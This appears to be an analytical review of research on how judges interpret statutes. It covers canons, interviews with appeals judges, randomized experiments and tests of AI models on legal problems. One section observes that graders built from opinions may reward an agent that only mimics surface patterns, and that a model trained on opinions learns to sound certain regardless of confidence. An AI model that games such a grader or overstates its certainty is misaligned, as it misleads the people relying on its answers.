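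Brudney and Ditslear are much more sceptical about canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. In *Canons of Construction and the Elusive Quest for Neutral Reasoning* (2005), they used regressions and simpler comparisons to study the canons in more than 600 Supreme Court workplace cases, and the results made them seriously doubt that canons guide judges consistently or impartially. They also identify a group of cases in which the Court under Chief Justice Rehnquist used canons to help defeat what Congress had demonstrably wanted. A textualist could reply that those cases show a dispute about method rather than misuse of the canons.

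Anita Krishnakumar's *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* reports less troubling results from 296 cases that the Supreme Court decided under Chief Justice Roberts. Substantive canons are rules of interpretation that favour certain policies. The rule of lenity, for instance, resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Krishnakumar found that conservative justices used such canons to reach liberal results as often, or nearly as often, as conservative ones, although critics say the canons let judges extract whatever meaning they like.

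The two findings about canons may both be right, since they cover different periods, subjects and kinds of canon. Krishnakumar's result counts against the idea that conservative justices cite substantive canons only when they want a conservative outcome. But it doesn't show that the canons determined the outcomes, because a justice could choose a liberal result based on precedent or common sense, then cite a canon to make the opinion more convincing.

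### Textualism and disagreement

The Supreme Court has moved away from the kind of evidence Brudney and Ditslear defend. *Supreme Court Litigators in the Age of Textualism* describes a shift over several decades towards dictionaries and comparisons with the wording of other laws. One study it cites found that the Court's use of legislative history fell between 1975 and 2016.

This shift should have made judges agree more if they disagreed mainly because each could find a helpful committee report. But textualist judges also have to choose among sources. *Oasis or Mirage*, a study of the Supreme Court's use of dictionaries, concludes that justices present definitions as an objective source of meaning but use them very subjectively.

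Judges can also disagree when they all argue from the text. Popkin discusses *Murphy v. Smith* (2018), in which a prisoner had won a lawsuit. The statute required that a portion of his award, "not to exceed 25%", be "applied to satisfy" his lawyer's fee. The lower court had taken 10%. Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, held that it had to take the full 25% if the fee was that large, because "to satisfy" a debt usually means to pay it off. The four dissenters, who were the Court's Democratic appointees, also relied on the text, answering that money can be "applied to satisfy" a debt without paying all of it.

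No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether textualism has narrowed or widened disagreement overall. The effect would be difficult to measure because the justices and the cases changed during the same years as the method. In a 2017 lecture that the Heritage Foundation published in 2018, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, said there was no definitive guide to whether a text is clear or ambiguous. He thought judges should therefore look for the best reading instead, and he believed they could do so neutrally in most cases. The close decision in *Murphy* shows that judges looking for the best reading can still reach two answers, though it doesn't refute him, since the Supreme Court hears unusually hard cases.

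### Interviews with 42 appeals judges

Abbe Gluck, a law professor, and Richard Posner, then an appeals judge, interviewed 42 federal appeals judges for *Statutory Interpretation on the Bench* (2018). None of the judges would call themselves textualists without qualification, and even those who cared most about text preferred labels such as "textualist-pragmatist". All 42 used legislative history, and very few said they read the whole statute or even began with its text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Do Judges Think of Chevron?* quotes the findings at length.

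No judge ranked purpose above text, and only one claimed to begin with purpose. Judges who emphasised purpose still said they wouldn't use it to give a statute a meaning its words couldn't bear. According to Popkin's extracts, 17 of the 42 judges advocated using dictionaries, while some others consulted them only for technical terms or to see how many meanings a word had.

Most judges resisted saying what their theory was. They said they worked case by case, and one told the interviewers, "I'm just a common law judge, and I make sense of it." Gluck and Posner call the usual approach "intentional eclecticism." Judges first try to understand the statute, the problem it addresses and the issue in the case, then consult whatever seems useful. On this account, most of them consider purpose as part of understanding the case generally, not as a separate step with its own test.

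A D.C. Circuit judge gave a more structured answer, reproduced in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. The judge first asks how much deference the court owes the agency and whether a precedent applies, then looks for a plain meaning, and only then turns to purpose, context and structure. The judge also said that "purpose matters a lot" and gave as an example the dispute over insurance subsidies under the Affordable Care Act, where Congress's purpose "couldn't be missed". Yet a purpose that seems obvious to one experienced judge may not persuade others on the same court. When that dispute came before a D.C. Circuit panel, a majority of two judges ruled against the subsidies, which the Supreme Court later upheld.

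All the judges interviewed said *Chevron* bound them. Five of the six on the D.C. Circuit admired the rule, but most of the others disliked it. Gluck and Posner then read a random sample of the judges' written opinions and found little sign of this dislike. The exceptions included three especially emphatic critics, who deferred to agencies less than half the time.

Gluck and Posner found no significant difference in method between Republican and Democratic appointees. The judges differed more by age, experience working in Congress and whether they sat on the D.C. Circuit. Younger judges relied more on rules and canons, while older judges spoke more openly about filling statutory gaps themselves.

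This can be consistent with the party gaps in judges' votes, because judges who all consider text, purpose, history and consequences can still reach different results by weighing them differently. The sample was also too small to detect moderate differences. If it had contained 21 appointees of each party, and about half of all the judges used a given tool, the parties' rates of use would have had to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to reach statistical significance.

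The judges were not a random sample, and they may have adjusted their answers to suit Posner, who was well known for his pragmatism and for criticising colleagues in public. Chris Walker raises this possibility in Notice & Comment's *Adler on Gluck & Posner on Judges as Statutory Interpreters*. This "Posner effect" would probably make judges sound more pragmatic and less textualist than they are. Walker also notes that Gluck and Posner expressly decline to generalise to other judges. Nearly all the interviews took place before President Trump's many first-term appointments, so today's appeals judges may be more committed to textualism.

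### Why judges leave out part of their reasoning

Judges often told Gluck and Posner that interpretive doctrine was a way to express results in opinions rather than a tool for deciding cases. Some called the canons "window dressing", though others found them useful in deciding. Most of the judges indicated that their opinions did not fully explain how they had reached a decision. Their reasons were that an opinion has to be acceptable to colleagues with different politics and that the public expects formal legal reasoning.

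Barnes and Feldman (2015), in *Rules of Law?*, recall Martin Shapiro's argument that courts' legitimacy depends on judges appearing neutral. If so, even a judge who knew that her sympathies had decided a case would have good reason to write as though the statute required the result.

Cox (2025) argues in *Super-Dicta* that a completely honest judge would also leave things out of her opinions. The judge knows the facts and the law but is unsure what she ought to do, perhaps because she favours one theory of interpretation but has some doubts about it. In the simplest example, a judge in a copyright case thinks it equally likely that she should rule for either side, so she could rationally toss a coin. If the defendant wins, she will write that his copying was fair use, although her actual reason was that the odds were even and the coin landed tails.

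Coin tosses are rare, but the same thing can happen when a judge weighs her doubts. Suppose a judge hears the poisoned driver's claim over the unlabelled solvent drums. She is 60% confident that textualism is the right method, and the text suggests that the label rule is a tax measure. She gives purposivism the other 40%, and the committee reports suggest that the rule protects drivers. She also thinks that wrongly rejecting the claim would be three times as bad as wrongly allowing it. The expected costs of a mistake are

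reject: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

allow: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

The judge therefore allows the claim and writes that the statute protects drivers, although she thinks the correct method probably gives the opposite answer. Cox argues that any rational way of handling uncertainty will often make a judge's actual reasons differ from the ones she publishes. Cox doesn't claim that this judge's approach is the right one, and she considers how to handle uncertainty an unsolved problem.

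The judge can't easily solve this by publishing her doubts. A textualist would write that the label rule is a tax measure, and a purposivist would write that it protects drivers. Neither would write that the judge was 60% sure of textualism, so an opinion that included this would be wrong under both methods she takes seriously. It could also distort the law, since the next driver's claim might depend on how confident an earlier judge had been. Cox concludes that a judge who responds rationally to such doubts can write an opinion that is transparent or objective, but not both.

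James Macleod, whom Cox cites, makes a good argument for more candour: judges who report how certain they are help later judges see which parts of the law are settled. Cox replies that this benefit may not matter if a rational judge can't disclose her doubts without defeating her own aim. Her theory also predicts that humble judges will write confident opinions, as judges who are certain do, so we can't tell from confident opinions which judges have doubts or how often her argument applies. The interviews support the general claim that judges omit some of their reasoning, but the judges mostly attributed this to the demands of colleagues and the public, not to the kind of uncertainty Cox describes.

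### Opinions as lessons and answer keys for machines

Developers who want an AI agent to interpret statutes can train it on a large supply of judicial opinions. But judges often intentionally leave out parts of the reasoning that produced the decision, as the computer scientist Katie Atkinson pointed out, citing Cox's work, in workshop proceedings that Lawfare published in 2026.

An AI system trained to imitate opinions would therefore learn how judges justify decisions, which may differ from how they make them. It would also learn to sound certain. If judges write that a statute "plainly" protects drivers both when they are 95% sure and when they are 55% sure, a system that copies them will too. A manager who asks the agent whether to ship the drums then couldn't tell from the wording whether the answer was nearly certain or little better than a guess. Split votes can reveal some of the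 doubt that opinions leave out.

Using opinions to grade an agent's reasoning creates a similar problem. A grader who checks whether the agent cited the same committee report as the court may penalise the agent for omitting a report that had no effect on the decision. The grader may also reward an agent that has merely learned to open with a sentence about the statute's general purpose, as many judges did in Czarnezki's cases. Some researchers represent legal arguments as graphs in which each step has its own supporting authority. The graphs make an argument easier to check, but a graph drawn from an opinion contains only the steps that the judge chose to publish.

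Opinions remain the best record of which arguments courts accept in public. Later judges have to follow or distinguish the published reasons for a decision, whatever the private ones were, so an agent predicting how a court will treat the label rule should study those reasons closely. Finding out whether a piece of evidence affected the answer takes a different method. A researcher can give an AI system the same case with and without the committee report and compare the results, but can't do this with a judge who has already decided the case.

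## Experiments in which judges decide the same case

Researchers can't rerun a decided case, so they give many judges the same invented one. They change one detail for a randomly chosen half of the judges and compare the two groups' decisions. Neither group gets harder cases or better lawyers, and no judge can defer to a colleague on the panel.

Experiments also make agreement easy to measure. A researcher needs Fischman's upper and lower limits only when she can't see how two judges would decide the same cases. If a share *m* of a large group gives one answer and the rest give the other, two members picked at random disagree with probability

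2*m*(1 − *m*).

With an 80–20 split, for example, they disagree 32% of the time.

### Water in the desert and a leaked police file

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two ambiguous statutes to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. About half the judges sat in trial courts and half in appeal courts, and most volunteered while attending judicial conferences. The students came from four law schools, including Harvard and Yale.

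The first statute forbids "depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water dispensers in a desert preserve on the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves. The other half read that the defendants belonged to an aid group and had left the water for migrants crossing the desert. Both groups had to decide whether leaving a reusable container counts as depositing junk or debris.

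The second statute makes it a crime for an official to "knowingly" violate a ban on disclosing confidential information about a citizen. A police officer had told his sister, who ran a family-planning centre, that a job applicant belonged to an activist group. He knew the information was confidential but said he had never heard of the statute. Participants had to decide whether he could be guilty without knowing about the ban. In one version, the centre gave information about abortion services and the applicant opposed abortion. In the other, the centre counselled women on alternatives to abortion and the applicant supported abortion rights.

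After these problems, participants said how much they agreed with four statements, including one that society would be better off with a more equal distribution of wealth. Kahan and his co-authors used the answers to place each person on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian (favouring collective responsibility for people's wellbeing). They expected hierarchical individualists to be harsher on the aid group and egalitarian communitarians to be harsher on the fence builders. In the police case, they expected hierarchical communitarians to disagree with egalitarian individualists.

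The public did what they expected. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found that the aid group had broken the littering law, but only 41% said so of the fence builders. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The first group was therefore 36 points more likely to find a violation when it presumably disliked the defendants, and the second group 22 points more likely. The average is 29 points, which matches the estimate from the researchers' statistical model. The model gives these estimates for all four groups, in percentage points with 95% margins of error:

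| Group | Littering | Police disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

A negative number means people leaned slightly against the result their outlook would favour. For judges and lawyers, the averages are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The judges' results were 20 times more consistent with no effect than with a 10-point effect, but less than three times more consistent with no effect than with a 5-point one. So the experiment is good evidence against a large political effect in these two cases, but only weak evidence against a small one.

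The students fell in between. In the police case, 86% of egalitarian individualists found a violation when the officer had helped the anti-abortion centre, compared with 65% when he had helped the other centre. Hierarchical communitarians showed the opposite pattern, at 63% and 78% respectively. The students' average effect didn't differ significantly from either zero or the public's.

The defendants' identity could matter legally in the littering case. Fence builders who come back to drink the water can also collect the empty containers, whereas the aid group left its containers for strangers. This difference would give everyone a reason to be harsher on the aid group, whatever their outlook. A shift that both outlooks share cancels out, because the measure averages movements in opposite directions.

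When the researchers asked about the risks of global warming and of legalising marijuana, the judges divided by political outlook, as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from this kind of bias only when reasoning about law. They borrow the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term "situation sense" for the trained ability to notice which facts matter in a case.

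Judges and lawyers who resist politics can still disagree with each other. The lawyers came close to agreement in the police case, where between 82% and 95% of those with the two relevant outlooks found a violation. In the littering case, between 25% and 40% did. If about a third of all the lawyers found a violation, two picked at random would disagree 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing coins. More than 62% of the judges sided with the defendants in each version of that case, so two judges could have disagreed up to 47% of the time. If the statute has one right answer and the majority found it, up to 38% of the judges were wrong, for reasons unrelated to their cultural outlook.

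Neither problem included a direct question about whom the statute protects. A judge could have asked whether water containers endanger wildlife, but the materials included no committee report or statement of aims to help her answer.

### Law students and the question of clarity

Judges often have to decide whether a statute is clear before they may consider other evidence of its meaning. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani's *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) tested whether the result people want influences this decision. According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, the study surveyed nearly 1,000 law students and found that those with strong views about who should win were less likely to call the statute ambiguous. The link tended to disappear when students were asked instead whether ordinary readers of English would disagree about its meaning.

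In a later study, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani asked more than 1,500 law students to interpret statutes in cases based on Supreme Court decisions. Each student said who should win as a matter of policy, then set that preference aside and chose the better reading. Some had to choose the reading they thought fitted the text's ordinary meaning, others the reading that ordinary readers would think fitted that meaning, and others the reading that fitted what the drafters intended.

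One defendant had sold a pornographic video and said he did not know that a performer was under 18. The statute applied to people who "knowingly" ship such material, and the question was whether he had to know her age. These are the shares of students who chose the government's reading, under which he did not:

| Student's policy preference | Own view of the ordinary meaning | View of how ordinary readers would read it |
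|---|---|---|
| Strongly for the government | 85% | 37% |
| Strongly for the defendant | 11% | 40% |

The change of wording removed a 74-point gap. It worked less well in other cases, such as one about false statements to the government, where students' views of how ordinary readers would understand the law still varied with their own preferences.

Asking about the drafters' intent, the question closest to protective purpose, reduced the influence of students' preferences much less than asking about ordinary readers did. Farnsworth and colleagues measured both preferences and readings on a four-point scale from the defendant's side to the government's. Across all the cases, students whose preference was one step closer to the government were on average 0.53 of a step closer in their view of the ordinary meaning. The figure was 0.48 for the drafters' intent and 0.21 for ordinary readers. The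 students had no legislative history to work from, so they may have guessed that the legislature wanted what they wanted. A judge with a committee report to consult might do better.

Students also tended to predict that courts would rule the way the students preferred. An adviser who predicts a judge's ruling to avoid deciding what a statute means may therefore bias the prediction in the same way.

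These surveys are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because the researchers randomly varied only the question, not the students' preferences. A student might first conclude that the statute favours the defendant and then feel that he ought to win. Her preference would then match her own reading but not necessarily her guess about how other people would read the law, which is the pattern the surveys found. Changing the order of the questions made no difference, which counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The students' agreement about ordinary readers also doesn't prove that they were right, since they could share a mistaken idea of how other people read.

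Most American courts tell judges to consult legislative history, and often an agency's view, only if the text is unclear. *If the Text Is Clear* (Samaha, 2018) tested whether 102 sitting appeals judges, mostly from state courts, could ignore this evidence when the text seemed clear. The issue in one case was whether a company had used a drug's name "in commerce openly" when it had only run safety tests and had not yet put the drug on sale. The issue in the other was whether an employer had penalised hourly workers by not paying them for the time they took off to vote.

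In the drug case, Samaha found little evidence that committee reports improperly influenced the judges. In the voting case, the agency's position seemed to influence them improperly. But he could not confirm that they had adjusted their view of the text's clarity to let in evidence they liked or keep out evidence they didn't. These results are some reason not to assume that judges behave like the students in the surveys, though the judges read only two short cases.

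### A war crimes appeal

Kahan's judges read a page or so about each case. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tried to get closer to real judging. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction in an international tribunal. The judges had the statute, briefs from both sides, the trial court's long judgment and an earlier appeal decision.

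The experiment used four versions of the case, varying two things independently. The earlier decision weakly supported either the defendant's position or the prosecution's, and the defendant was either more or less sympathetic, in ways that had no bearing on whether he was guilty.

| What varied | Effect on how often judges affirmed the conviction |
|---|---|
| Whether the precedent leaned for or against the defendant | None that the experiment could detect |
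| Whether the defendant was more or less sympathetic | A difference of 45 percentage points |

Law professors surveyed by the researchers had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics. The appeals judges Gluck and Posner interviewed had said that opinions leave out part of the reasoning, and the judges in this experiment seem to have left out a part they may not have noticed themselves.

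Judges who ignored the precedent did not necessarily make a mistake, because the law allowed them to give it no weight. It didn't bind them, and Spamann and Klöhn deliberately made it weak by using either a passing remark or a decision that a judge could plausibly distinguish on its facts.

The effect of sympathy is harder to defend. If the defendant's personality is legally irrelevant and the appeal has a right answer, that answer is the same in both versions. The average error rate must then be at least half of 45%, or 22.5%, by the same reasoning as for two judges with different rates. Even if the law left the result open, a defendant's chances should not depend so heavily on whether judges find him sympathetic.

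The samples were very small, though, with between six and eleven judges for each of the four versions. With about 16 judges for each defendant, the margin of error on the 45-point difference is roughly 35 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 10 to about 80 points. Most participants were trial judges, and the researchers had asked them to act as appeals judges in an unfamiliar field of law.

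The two experiments looked for different kinds of influence, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Kahan's finding that legally irrelevant facts hardly affected judges. Kahan's measure detects only facts that push judges with opposite outlooks in opposite directions, so it would miss the effect of a defendant whom almost everyone dislikes. Two judges who hear his appeal might both affirm the conviction for the same bad reason, which is a correlated error. Shared sympathies may also have been weaker in Kahan's littering case, where judges of both outlooks were only slightly harsher on the aid group.

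Law students can't easily stand in for judges in these experiments. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools on the same materials. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, and the students' decisions were associated with the law but not with sympathy. Kahan's students, by contrast, seemed more open to irrelevant influences than his judges. The student surveys on ambiguity may therefore overstate or understate the bias of judges.

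### A car accident under a rule or a standard

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to work out which state's law applied. The researchers independently varied three things: which side the law favoured, whether the law was a rule or a standard, and which side was more sympathetic. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

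A rule ties the answer to a specific fact. For example, a rule might apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A standard requires a broader judgment, such as which state has the closest connection with the dispute. Lawyers usually expect a rule to leave judges less freedom.

The experiment found at best weak evidence either that the law affected the judges' decisions or that rules constrained the judges more than standards did, and no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. Researchers have since given this case and the war crimes appeal to AI systems, so it matters what counts as an error by the human judges.

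In a design like this, an error is a decision for the side that the law in the judge's version does not favour. Let *p* be the share of judges who decide for the plaintiff when the law favours her, and *q* the share who do so when the law favours the defendant. With equal numbers of judges in both groups, the average error rate is

((1 − *p*) + *q*)/2 = (1 − (*p* − *q*))/2.

The difference *p* − *q* is the effect of the law. If the law has no effect, judges are wrong half the time by this definition, however carefully they reason. They are wrong 40% of the time if the law moves decisions by 20 percentage points, and 20% of the time if it moves them by 60 points.

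These decisions are all errors only if the law required the other result. Under the rule, it plausibly did, since the location of an accident is seldom in doubt, although courts have traditionally recognised exceptions, for example when another state's law offends their own state's public policy. Under the standard, one judge might give more weight to where the drivers live and another to where they crashed. Both could be applying the standard correctly, although the researcher would mark one of them wrong. An "error rate" under a standard therefore includes lawful discretion as well as mistakes, just as disagreement among judges reflects both error and indeterminacy in the law.

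The experiment was also too small to show that the law hardly matters. With about 30 judges in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Testing whether the law has more effect under a rule than under a standard meant comparing four groups of about 15 judges, so the two effects had to differ by around 50 points. The law could have changed quite a few judges' decisions, and the rule could have constrained judges noticeably more than the standard, without producing a clear result. The experiment could also have missed an effect of sympathy, though one as large as the 45 points in the war crimes appeal would probably have been visible.

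### Why voting studies find more politics

Kahan's results can be put on roughly the same scale as those of the voting studies. In Miles and Sunstein's data, judges were about 16 points more likely to uphold an agency's reading when it suited their presumed politics, averaged over the two parties' appointees. The comparable estimate for Kahan's judges is −5 points, with a range from −17 to 7. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates.

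Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of political influence each method can detect. Kahan and colleagues chose facts that should not affect any legal argument, but in agency cases the politics are often part of the legal question. A judge who thinks a labour statute exists to protect workers will accept more of the readings that favour them, and that view may be part of why a Democratic president appointed her. Kahan and colleagues regard such disagreement over purpose as ordinary legal reasoning and object to studies that count it as political bias. Their example is antitrust law, which Justice William O. Douglas thought should break up economic power and Robert Bork thought should protect consumers.

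An earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci fits this account. Judges' political values affected their views on whether the death penalty was constitutional, which requires a value judgment, but not their rulings on whether to admit evidence about its effect on crime. Law students' political values affected both.

This largely removes the contradiction, but it is not very reassuring about protective purpose. A judge's values can legitimately affect their decision about whom a statute protects. People who have to obey the statute still get different answers from different judges, whether or not a legal scholar would call the difference bias.

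Kahan and colleagues also blame the selection of hard cases for litigation, but selection can instead make a court's record understate its bias. If everyone knows that the court's judges share a political leaning, people with claims those judges would reject may never sue.

Kahan's two cases allow a rough check on whether judges didn't divide by political outlook because the problems were easy. The police case may have been too easy to reveal much. If 87% of judges find a violation, about the lawyers' rate, two groups of equal size can differ by at most 26 points. The littering case was harder and left more room for politics, yet the judges still didn't divide by outlook. But the estimate for that case is less precise and is consistent with a political effect of up to 14 points. The experiment therefore shows less about hard cases than the average over both problems suggests.

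Low stakes are a less convincing explanation. Judges may find it easier to be neutral when their decision won't send anyone to prison, but the public also had nothing at stake and still divided sharply. The war crimes appeal was just as hypothetical, and the federal judges still seem to have responded to the defendant's character. The seriousness of the imagined case may matter more. Samaha describes an experiment in which some judges learned of a confession that the police had obtained improperly. Those judges were consistently more willing to convict when the charge was robbery and murder, but not when the charge was less serious.

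Short materials might also make it easier to stay neutral, because a judge can quickly find the legal point and ignore everything else. The war crimes appeal, with its long documents and large sympathy effect, supports this idea. The car accident case counts against it, since judges had almost as much time and sympathy had no detectable effect. Neither experiment varied the amount of material or used a fact chosen to divide judges by political outlook, so they can't show whether longer materials would have split Kahan's judges politically.

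The judges who volunteer may be unusual too. Kahan's volunteers knew that the study was about legal reasoning, and some may have recognised a case about migrants or abortion as a test of their neutrality. They held sharply different views on climate change and marijuana, so they had political opinions, but they may have cared more than most judges about keeping those opinions out of their work. They were also all state judges, whereas the voting studies covered federal judges, whom presidents had chosen, often with their legal views in mind. Researchers could test the effects of both recruitment and difficulty by asking federal appeals judges, deciding alone, to interpret statutes that have already divided their courts.

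## AI systems tested on legal interpretation

Researchers have given AI models some of the legal problems they gave to judges and ordinary people. A model can answer one problem hundreds of times with a single detail changed, so these experiments can be much larger than those on judges. But developers replace their models every few months, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

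### The war crimes appeal and the car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had designed. As in the original experiment, they varied the direction of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy. Law students had shown the same pattern, while federal judges had been influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules and ignores everything else.

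CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the appeal comes from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The actual judgment may therefore have been in GPT-4o's training data. But memorizing the outcome can't easily explain the result, because it would have pushed the answers the same way in every version of the case, and GPT-4o's answers changed with the precedent.

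The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate than the judges. Judges were free to give the weak precedent no weight, so always following it may give it too much. Disregarding the defendant's personality, as GPT-4o did, is easier to defend.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran then gave GPT-5 the car accident problem that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger is hurt while riding with a friend, and the decision-maker must determine which state's law applies. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for the judges, according to press accounts. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the paper.

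If judges are right 52% of the time in an experiment with this design, the law in their version of the case moved their decisions by only about four percentage points.

The gap between the judges' 52% and GPT-5's 100% only partly reflects accuracy, because some of the judges had to apply a standard instead of a rule, and two careful judges can apply a standard differently. GPT-5's perfect score on the standard means that it always chose the answer the researchers had marked as correct. Its perfect score on the rule is better evidence of accuracy.

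The experiment also compares 61 judges with a single model. Repeated runs of GPT-5 measure how consistent it is, while the judges' results measure how much they differ from one another. A judge who solved the problem correctly would probably do so again a week later, but the experiment could not test this.

Posner doesn't conclude that courts should replace judges with AI. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he suggested that applying rules so strictly may be a weakness. He said law students are similarly rigid and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In his view, good judging also depends on experience and an understanding of society. Models learn mainly from published opinions, which he calls the "official story" of how judges decide.

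These two experiments give little support to the idea that the judges departed from the law to prevent injustice, though a judge who does so may well be doing her job better than one who never does. In the war crimes appeal, the judges responded to facts that should not have mattered. In the car accident case, their decisions had little to do with either the law or how sympathetic the parties were, so their departures from the law look more like difficulty with a technical problem under time pressure than like mercy. However, an experiment with 61 judges could have missed a modest effect of sympathy.

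*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a different objection, which would apply even to a model that was always right. It argues that any person or computer can produce words that look like a legal interpretation, but that a legitimate interpretation requires "something more", and that supporters of AI interpretation have no plausible account of what that is. This is a serious problem for a court that wants a model to decide a dispute between other people. It matters less for an agent deciding whether to ship unlabelled drums, because the agent, like a human dispatcher, has to form some view of the law before it can act.

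### Answers that change with the wording of the question

In one insurance dispute, a federal appeals judge asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He reasoned that because models learn from so much ordinary writing, their answers might reflect how ordinary people use a word.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 invented insurance claims. Each claim described a policy and a loss, and the models had to answer whether the policy covered the loss, given how ordinary English speakers would understand a key word. The researchers gave every claim to 15 models in nine wordings. Some only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or changed the order of the options. Others changed the question to whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage.

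The 15 models and 138 claims make 2,070 combinations, and the model gave the same answer to all nine wordings of the question in only nine of them. When one version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model was asked whether it agreed that the person was "not covered" instead of "covered", its rate of finding coverage changed by 46 percentage points.

The figure of nine out of 2,070 overstates how erratic the best model was. Fourteen of the 15 were models that anyone can download, many of them small, and three of those 14 gave the same answer to all 138 claims when asked the basic question. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. One of the wordings also contains a double negative, asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, which people find hard to follow too. The test used the first word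 of each model's answer, which left no room for the model to reason first, as newer models usually do.

About 30 people had judged each claim in an earlier survey, so Purushothama and colleagues could also compare the models with ordinary readers. With the best question wording, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view for 83% of the claims. Always answering "covered" would have been right for 61%. In one claim, an artist fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, and the tub cracks and leaks. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people favoured it.

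These percentages probably don't describe current models, and they come from insurance contracts rather than statutes. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which a user rewords a question until the model gives the answer he wants. This practical danger is likely to remain relevant longer than the percentages. A manager who wants the solvent drums to leave today could ask the dispatch agent about the label rule in nine ways and act on the one favourable reply, which he couldn't do with a judge.

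Wording affects people's answers as well. In the surveys by Farnsworth and colleagues, law students answered very differently when asked how they read a statute themselves than when asked how ordinary readers would read it. But a student could reasonably give different answers to those two questions, whereas the nine wordings in the insurance test are all versions of the same question.

### Instructions to follow the text or the purpose

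*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of textualism against purposivism, though it uses rules for chatbots instead of statutes. He and colleagues turned the principles Anthropic had published for training its Claude models into 56 rules, including "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment."

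Five models then judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations with people complied with each rule. Anyone can download the five models, two of which are from Alibaba's Qwen series, two from Google's Gemma series and one from Meta's Llama series. Each model answered only yes or no, with a confidence score. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, they disagreed in 94% of conversations.

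He and colleagues picked the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. The models judged every reply 13 times, once with no advice on how to read the rule and once under each of 12 methods of interpretation. Ten of these were versions of canons of construction. The other two were general approaches:

- The "narrow" instruction, modelled on textualism, told the model to use the ordinary meaning of the words and not to guess at the intention behind them.
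- The "broad" instruction, modelled on purposivism, told it to ask what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted to achieve, even if that meant departing from the literal text.

To measure disagreement, they used entropy, which is zero when every model gives the same answer and highest when the answers are evenly divided. If a share *p* of the models says yes, the entropy is

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

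With five models, a 5–0 vote scores 0, a 4–1 vote 0.72 and a 3–2 vote 0.97, so lower scores mean more agreement. The table gives the average score over all conversations.

| What the rule requires of a reply | No method | Narrow (text) | Broad (purpose) | Lowest of the 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
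| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Giving the models a method usually made them agree more, but neither textualism nor purposivism was clearly better at this. Averaged over the five rules, disagreement fell from 0.67 with no method to 0.58 with the narrow instruction and 0.59 with the broad one. The models agreed more under the narrow instruction for two rules and more under the broad one for three. At least for vague rules and these five models, the experiment does not support the argument textualists sometimes make that their method leaves readers less room to differ.

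The methods may also account for less of the extra agreement than the table suggests. When He and colleagues gave a model a method, they also told it that many rules contain ambiguities that a judge must resolve. They left this warning out of the prompt with no method, so the warning could have caused some of the extra agreement. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

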